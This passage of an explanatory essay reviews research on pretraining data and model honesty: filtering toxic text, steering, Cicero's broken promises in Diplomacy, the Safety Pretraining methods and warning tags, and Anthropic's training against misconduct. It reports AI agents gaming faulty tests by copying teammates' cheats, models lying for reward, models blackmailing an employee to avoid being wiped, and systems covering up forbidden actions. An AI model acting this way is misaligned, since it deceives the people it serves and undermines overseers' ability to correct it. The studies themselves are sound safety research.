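The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and lowered performance on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%, although some of that drop may be due to having less text. The mildest filter removed 2% and made almost no difference. Longpre and colleagues also removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The model trained on the remaining text was the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset, and its question answering improved by 1.7%.

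Removing books had a similar drawback. Books made up about 7% of one corpus and contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. A model trained without them scored about 6% lower on a combined measure of toxic output, but it also scored about 1% lower at recognising toxicity and 2.7% lower at answering questions.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of fairly clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. As the share of 4chan text increased, the models became better at detecting toxicity. Their own output also became more toxic, up to a share of 20%.

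The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by adding a direction to their internal activations, as described earlier. The next table compares a model trained without 4chan posts with one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise means that steering has made the model worse at predicting language in general.

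| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Steering damaged the 4chan model more at the higher settings, so it is fairer to compare settings that did roughly equal damage. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model both raised the loss to almost 2.9. At those settings, the clean model's toxicity score was 19.8 and the 4chan model's was 8.2. Adding more than 10% 4chan data made steering less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

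Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to every other feature's, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another's. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincided with the one for informal speech, steering the model away from insults would also make it worse at chatting. In a tiny artificial network, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. The evidence from the language models is weaker. Simple classifiers that read toxicity from the internal state were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most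 4chan text.

Some ordinary post-training also worked better on the 4chan model. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers brought its toxicity down to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, while fine-tuning on good answers made much less difference. Both models were vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat safeguards, which succeeded at least 80% of the time without steering. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one.

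If deceit works the same way as toxicity, removing lies from the corpus could make it harder to train a model not to lie. Li and colleagues did not test this. Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect it, since they found a feature in GPT-4o that responds to one character deceiving another. But 4chan posts are openly abusive, and a model trained on many polite lies may not learn as clear a direction for them.

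### How a model can learn deceit from reward

A model trained on text without a single lie might still become dishonest if its developer later trains it to get results. For example, a developer might use reinforcement learning to train a model to sell used cars. The model has already learned from honest text that buyers avoid cars with worn clutches, and that people know only what they have seen or heard. During training it tries different replies with many buyers, and sometimes it says that the clutch is new when it isn't, perhaps by mistake. More of those conversations end in a sale, so the training makes such replies more likely.

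The quantity that this training increases is the expected reward. If $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the model sends message $m$, $P(a \mid m)$ the probability that the listener responds with action $a$, and $R(a)$ the reward for that action, then

$$J = \sum_m \pi(m) \sum_a P(a \mid m)\, R(a).$$

This formula does not depend on whether $m$ is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sale earns a reward of 1 and that half of buyers buy after an honest description. If 80% buy when falsely told that the clutch is new, the expected reward is 0.8 for lying and 0.5 for honesty. But if half of the buyers ask a mechanic first, and the seller loses 1 for each lie a mechanic exposes, the expected reward for lying is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.1$, and the training favours honesty.

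Filtering could slow this process, since a model that has never read a sales lie may rarely produce one for training to reward. Preventing it would probably require a filter to remove much more than deceptive text. To lie, the model in the example has to understand that people can hold false beliefs, but it also needs that understanding to explain a mistake to a confused customer.

Qwen3-8B became less honest after training for profit, which fits this account. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* reports that models learned to lie when training rewarded answers judged truthful by an evaluator who made systematic mistakes. Where the evaluator was reliably wrong, repeating the error earned more reward than correcting it. However, these models had all been trained on human writing first, so the results cannot show that reward alone is enough to produce dishonesty.

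### Cicero

Meta's developers tried to get honest behaviour from Cicero, a program built on a model trained on text containing a great many lies. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games.

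Cicero's developers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on text from the internet, and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people. They used a lie detector to select "truthful" situations from these games for training a second model, which predicted players' moves from their conversations and was then used to label every message with the plan it implied. They did not use the detector to remove lies from the text they used to teach Cicero to talk.

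The labels affected what Cicero learned from lies. Suppose England promises to support France and then attacks. The second model labelled the promise with a plan to support France, as if an honest player had written it. Cicero therefore learned to write messages that matched whatever plan it received. If the developers had labelled the promise with England's real moves, Cicero would have learned that players who plan to attack offer support. During a game, a separate planning program gave Cicero the moves it really intended to make that turn.

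Even with this method, Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and then break it without warning, because it recalculated the plan every time it sent or received a message. It could also mislead by choosing what to say. In the supplement to the same paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a filter that selected messages likely to influence the other player in Cicero's favour. They point out that the same kind of control could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them.

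Critics disputed the claim that Cicero was honest. In a 2023 survey also called *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues found messages they considered premeditated deception and outright lies. In one game, Cicero convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues concluded that Cicero regularly broke its commitments.

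Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, counted broken commitments in 24 games between Cicero and people. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. The count is rough, because only about half of the messages their software flagged were really broken commitments. The software also could not tell a lie from a change of plan, and it missed vaguer deceptions such as a false offer of alliance. The survey shows that Cicero did deceive people, but these figures suggest that it broke specific promises less often than people did.

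The people in these games had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. They knew a computer was playing, and they were poor at spotting lies anyway. People said they had lied in 45 of their messages to each other, and the recipients spotted five. A test that relied on users to report deceit would therefore have measured their suspicion of the machine.

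Cicero may also have had little to gain from lying. It won 20 of the 24 games, mainly through its skill at moving pieces. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another, the most useful form of communication added an average of 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while playing as France added 2.8. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Andrew Goff, a leading player who worked on the project, says that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that it had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data" to become good. Players who feel betrayed can retaliate for the rest of the game, which can make lying unprofitable.

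### Cheating picked up from other agents

A model can also pick up bad conduct from what it reads while it works, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone.

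Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

Many agents cheated without an example to follow, even though they had just read a rule against it. Vaid showed some of them an empty record and added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This raised the number that cheated from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

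Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network, and after three more rounds the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12%.

The effect was strong but did not last long. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate dropped to 39%. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Because the models' parameters never changed, the bad example mostly stopped affecting agents once they could no longer see it.

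Filtering training data doesn't control what a model reads after release. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous facts when a prompt supplied them, and a model that reads a teammate's cheat in code is similarly given a working method. Nobody knows whether a model trained without any accounts of cheating would copy the cheat less often. It might copy it more often, because it would be less able to recognise the code as a cheat.

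Claude Opus 5.5, however, resisted the example and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It understood the fault well enough to describe it, so it did not behave well simply because it had missed the fault. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why it behaved so differently from the other models.

### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed human deception from a whole pretraining corpus and then tested a model trained on the remaining text. Existing experiments removed or added writing about AI, abusive language or technical knowledge, and their results may not apply to deception.

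The computing would be affordable, at about $175,000 for five models at the price that Tice and colleagues paid. The first model could train on the ordinary corpus, the second on a corpus without text that deceives its reader, and the third on a corpus without any depiction or report of deceit. The fourth could train on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, to separate the effect of removing deceit from the effect of having less text. The fifth could repeat the first with a different random starting point, to give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. All five would then need the same post-training and the same tests, including whether they could warn a widow about the currency fund.

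The hard part would be filtering well enough to interpret the result. If a model trained on the filtered text lied as often as the ordinary one, deceit might not depend on the corpus, or the classifier might have missed most of the lies. Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by writing an artificial corpus in which they know what every speaker believes, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia. They could write two versions of the same conversations, one with lies and one without, train a small model on each, and then reward both models for negotiating better deals. If the model trained without lies started to lie as quickly as the other, reward alone would be enough to teach deceit, at least in a world that simple.

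## Keeping the text and changing what the model learns from it

A developer who can't cleanly filter out deceit and cruelty can leave most of the corpus in place and try to change what a model learns from it. The developer can have a language model rewrite harmful pages so that they explain the harm, or mark those pages without changing their wording. Developers can also add examples of good behavior, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about well-behaved AI systems, or add explanations of why some behavior is better than others.

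### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tried most of these methods on models with 1.7 billion parameters. It first scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, two cheaper classifiers scored the rest, and each of those pages got the higher of their two scores. A page scored 0 only if it was suitable for children. Mild swearing scored 1, a brief mention of a controversial topic 2, and stereotypes or moderate violence 3. Extremist beliefs, slurs, threats and detailed references to crime scored 4 or 5.

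For pages that scored 1 to 3, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write a new version for schoolchildren aged about 11 to 14, in a format such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. They told the model to keep all the main ideas and explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

The researchers thought the pages that scored 4 or 5 were too harmful for this treatment. They had a model turn each one into a dialogue in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and may suggest an alternative. They then turned these dialogues into short educational articles, each with a moral lesson.

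After pretraining, all the models received similar post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, they all refused nearly every harmful request in the tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

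| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

The additions did not make the models noticeably worse at other things. Average scores on nine general tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for the versions that Maini and colleagues compared. In their introduction, they mention a modest rise in unnecessary refusals, but their test on 300 harmless requests showed none.

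Each version from the third row down includes the additions above it, so the table can't show what the refusals or the moral lessons would achieve alone. Maini and colleagues say the moral lessons brought the largest gain, although by their figures the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points and the moral lessons by 5.1. But the gain from the moral lessons is more surprising, because they are articles in which nobody asks an assistant for anything, while the refusal dialogues closely resemble the test.

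### Why the safest text did worst

The model trained only on pages that scored 0 complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any. Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity fits this, because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it.

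However, the filter removed a lot of harmless text as well. It could remove a page for a mild swear word or a passing mention of religion, which left the model with a less varied corpus. The classifiers also made mistakes. While choosing between them, the researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B had given a score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because it opened with a joke about the sun destroying the earth. A small Qwen model had marked some Christmas worksheets for young children as illegal activity. The researchers used neither model for the final scores, but the pair of classifiers they chose also flagged too many safe pages, which they had deliberately accepted to avoid missing harmful ones.

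The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing harmful text from the effect of removing a lot of ordinary text with it. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of text at random, or only the pages that scored 4 or 5.

The test also measured obedience, not honesty. If a user asks for a fraudulent email and the model writes it, the model has helped deceive someone else but hasn't lied to the user. A model trained on the safest pages might comply with such requests more often and still deceive its own users less. The 43.8% figure is a warning to developers who plan to filter heavily and rely on post-training for refusals, since those refusals may wear off more easily. It is little evidence of whether removing deceit from a corpus would make a model more honest.

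### A rewritten postcard

One of the pages that Maini and colleagues rewrote shows a postcard of a lynching. In June 1920, a white mob in Duluth, Minnesota, murdered three Black men, and a photograph of the bodies went on sale as a postcard. The page's text is a short caption followed by the usual clutter of an image gallery. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. Maini and colleagues print only the opening of this conversation, so some of the details missing from it could appear later.

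| | Original page | Opening of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Duluth, Minnesota, 1920 | "A long time ago", in "our country" |
| Victims | Three Black victims, two of them hanging and one on the ground | "Some people hanging from trees" |
| What the postcard was for | Such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States | Not mentioned |
| Cause | Not mentioned, though the gallery's category includes race riots | Racism and a lack of respect for people who are different |
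| Judgement | None | "Very hurtful things" and "a very painful part of our history" |
| Website clutter | A count of images and an invitation to sign in | Removed |

The rewrite has some advantages. It names racism as the cause, which the caption leaves readers to work out, and it shows how an adult might explain an atrocity to a child. A model trained on it is unlikely to learn that lynching is a neutral subject for an image gallery.

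But most of the facts needed to look up the event are gone. The opening gives no town or year and doesn't identify the victims as Black. The trees are invented. The original mentions none, and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post. Also missing is the most revealing fact in the caption, that people bought these postcards as souvenirs, which shows that the murderers had many admirers and did not expect punishment. A parent might reasonably keep that fact from a young child, but an assistant needs it to help a historian.

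The tone also changes. The caption is flat, which will make it more disturbing to many readers. The parent calls the murders "hurtful", a word parents also use about teasing.

The caption is reporting text and doesn't praise the murderers, so a rewrite had little to correct. Rewriting suits committing text better. A rewrite of the invented fraudster's email could keep the promise of 3% a month, the Friday deadline and the two neighbours, and explain how each one discourages the reader from checking. It would be much like the consumer warning already in the corpus.

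The rewriting instructions make even this difficult, because they require every sentence to be safe when read by itself. A quotation from the fraudster would have to be removed or changed. That rule works better for slurs than for lies. Iago's friendly advice to Othello is safe by itself, so a program that rewrote the play one sentence at a time could leave it unchanged.

Maini and colleagues also struggled with lost detail. Their first instructions produced summaries that often skipped important points, and a second attempt was too wordy and still left things out. They got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud. Newer models would probably keep more of the facts, but the instructions would still conflict with each other, because some facts about cruelty are upsetting however carefully a teacher introduces them.

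### How warning tags work

Labelling harmful text keeps all of its details. Korbak and colleagues tested an early form of this, conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They labelled text as good or bad during pretraining, so that their models learned a separate distribution for each kind:

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(x \mid \text{bad}).$$

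An ordinary model learns a mixture of good and bad text. With conditional training, a developer can put the "good" label before the model's reply and get text like the good text, although the model has also read the bad. The method reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten in small models. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, *Safety Pretraining* was only the second academic paper directly on the subject, and it appeared more than two years after the first.

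Maini and colleagues used a single label, a special token that stands for "potentially unsafe content". They inserted it at random positions in each harmful passage, one for about every 20 tokens, and never put it in safe text. During training, the model has to predict this warning tag just as it predicts every other token. It can't predict the exact positions, because they are random, but it can learn which kinds of text contain tags. If $h$ is the text so far, the best prediction is roughly

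$$P(\text{tag} \mid h) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful} \mid h).$$

A model trained this way therefore estimates how likely the text is to be harmful each time it predicts a token. Developers can use that estimate when the model generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several possible continuations of a text, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. Maini and colleagues added a step that checks, for each extended continuation, the probability the model assigns to a tag as the next token. Their software discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then retains the most probable continuations from the rest.

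Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is writing to a neighbour about an investment and has four ways to continue.

| Continuation | Probability | Probability that a tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply by Friday or lose your place | 0.40 | 0.040 | Discarded |
| Two of your neighbours have already joined | 0.30 | 0.030 | Discarded |
| Ask an independent adviser first | 0.20 | 0.002 | Kept, and ranked first |
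| All investments carry some risk | 0.10 | 0.001 | Kept, and ranked second |

Real software applies the same principle to single tokens. The model can still produce the first two sentences, but the search steers away from them. The search always discards half of the continuations, even if none are harmful. If all four were lies, it would keep the two that looked least suspicious.

Tags worked much better when Maini and colleagues used them in pretraining as well as post-training. After the mathematics problems, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% when they used tags only in post-training. Of the three tag densities they tried, one tag for every 20 tokens worked best. All the density tests also included the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, so nobody knows how well the tags would work alone.

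A classifier's mistakes do less harm when it tags text than when it removes it, because a news report tagged by mistake stays in the corpus and the model can still learn its facts. But if a classifier tagged most court opinions about fraud, the search would tend to steer an assistant away from explaining frauds, including to someone who had just received a suspicious email. Tags also can't help with lies that the classifier misses. If it missed a seller's false claim that an item cost $2.50, the model would learn the claim as safe text.

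### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Maini and colleagues tested a small model, mainly on requests from users. Anthropic has tried similar ideas on much larger models, in situations where the model itself could manipulate someone. In one fictional test, an assistant learns from a company's email that an employee called Kyle plans to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

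In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to gaps in safety training. At the time of Claude 4, most of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the test gives the model tools and a job. They think the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what it had learned in pretraining that an AI in such a story would do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the assistant had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training had become tied to the Claude character.

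They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation, which helped surprisingly little. They then generated new examples with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. In these, the assistant behaved as well as before but also explained its actions. The table gives average results on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

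| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good actions in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with reasons, in situations like the test | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gives advice. These conversations look much less like the test, so their success is better evidence of a general change. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and the rate rose to 19% when the researchers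 skipped that revision.

Training directly on situations like the test can also suppress the behaviour being measured without making the model better on other audits, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers. The test is then less useful, even though the model has barely changed.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Although the stories did not involve blackmail, training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Stories let the researchers describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a boundary, but the researchers don't know whether those details mattered or whether stories about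 any AI that was kind and ethical would have worked as well.

All of these models had been trained on ordinary web text, so the results are more evidence that good examples can work even when the bad ones aren't removed. But the tests covered only three kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

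Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, was less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His account is consistent with the results on advice and stories, which show that some methods generalise better than others, but it makes it risky to assume that a model that refuses to blackmail Kyle will also be honest about a failed piece of work.

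Lindsey adds that such failures may become harder to find by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A developer who keeps the harmful text and relies on reasons to counteract it therefore needs another way to check that the reasons had an effect, such as examining the model's internal activations.

### Which stories about AI to keep

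Some people want developers to go further and make large-scale changes to what the corpus says about AI. They would remove much of the discussion of AI safety and many stories about hostile machines, then generate millions of stories in which AI systems help and protect people. They argue that a model learns in post-training that it is an AI, so it will draw on the AI characters it has read about, and in films and safety research those characters often deceive people. Changing the mixture of text costs little compared with training a leading model.

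In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) argues that removing examples of people behaving badly isn't enough, and that models also need stories about robots behaving well. He compares current practice to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something going right.

The best reply is that pretraining may matter less than this suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. Removing the discussion of AI could also have side effects. One reader, commenting on Tice and colleagues' results, guessed that it would make models better behaved overall but cause various smaller kinds of misalignment, because a model might not understand its actions as people do. For example, a model that has never read about an AI hiding a mistake from its developers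 may not realise why that would worry them.

These objections apply more to removing text than to adding it. Adding good stories has few drawbacks and leaves the safety research in the corpus, so an assistant can still learn from it how to help safety researchers.

Removing stories about dangerous artificial beings would also affect writing much older than science fiction. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, the god Hephaestus makes Pandora out of earth and water, and Hermes gives her lies and a deceitful character so that Zeus can use her to punish humanity. In another Greek myth, the bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing rocks at ships. A filter for stories about artificial beings that deceive or kill people should remove both if it works as intended.

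One reason to keep the myths, even though many of them are not good moral lessons, is that later writers assume their readers know them. A Trojan horse, for example, is a program that hides something harmful inside something useful, and the name makes little sense without the story of the Greeks who hid inside a wooden horse. In Virgil's version, a Greek called Sinon lets the Trojans capture him and invents a reason for them to take the horse into the city. A reader sees how he wins their trust, who doubts him and what happens to the Trojans because they believe him.

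One argument for filtering is that a model may learn to imitate Sinon as well as to recognise him. The consequences in a story don't always prevent imitation, and the horse succeeded for the Greeks. The assistant in *Story Imprinting* copied a helpful character's bad behaviour, and Odysseus, who is usually credited with the plan, is one of the most admired characters in Greek literature. But removing the myths would be a poor solution, because later books retell them so often that a filter would have to remove a large part of European literature too. Adding commentary, or stories in which an assistant notices a trick like Sinon's, would leave the originals intact.

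### The same tools in a censor's hands

Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann raise a political objection to all of these methods in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). They argue that a method for making a model follow certain values works equally well whoever chooses the values. A classifier that finds pages about bomb-making could be retrained to find pages about a massacre that a government wants people to forget.

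They consider filtering before pretraining the most expensive and most thorough of these tools. If a fact is missing from the corpus, a model can't output it unless later training or the user supplies it. Their main evidence comes from China, where AI companies remove "problematic" text and compile keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

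Censorship can also affect models whose developers don't want it and apply no political filter. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models give censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the Chinese text available for training.

Governments censored text long before language models existed, and they don't need research on deceit to make a list of forbidden words. Ball and Hackemann accept that alignment research prevents serious harm and don't ask researchers to stop. They want more competition between models and better ways for outsiders to audit them. For a corpus, better auditing could mean publishing the rules, the classifier and a sample of the text that was removed or changed. Maini and colleagues released their classifier and rewritten text, so other people can look for errors like the trees in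 Duluth.

This reply is weaker for filters aimed at manipulation. A word list is crude, and people under censorship often get round one with hints and coded phrases. A classifier good enough to recognise a polite lie might also recognise polite dissent, so progress on the hardest part of this problem would also help censors.

The objection also affects the choice between rewriting and labelling. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which influences people without their knowledge. Deleting the Duluth page could leave a model unable to answer a question about it, and the user might notice. Rewriting the page could lead the model to give a fluent answer that leaves out the victims' race, and a user who didn't already know the history would have no reason to suspect anything was missing. A warning tag leaves the page unchanged, and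 a developer who later decides the tag was a mistake can stop steering the model away from such text without retraining it.
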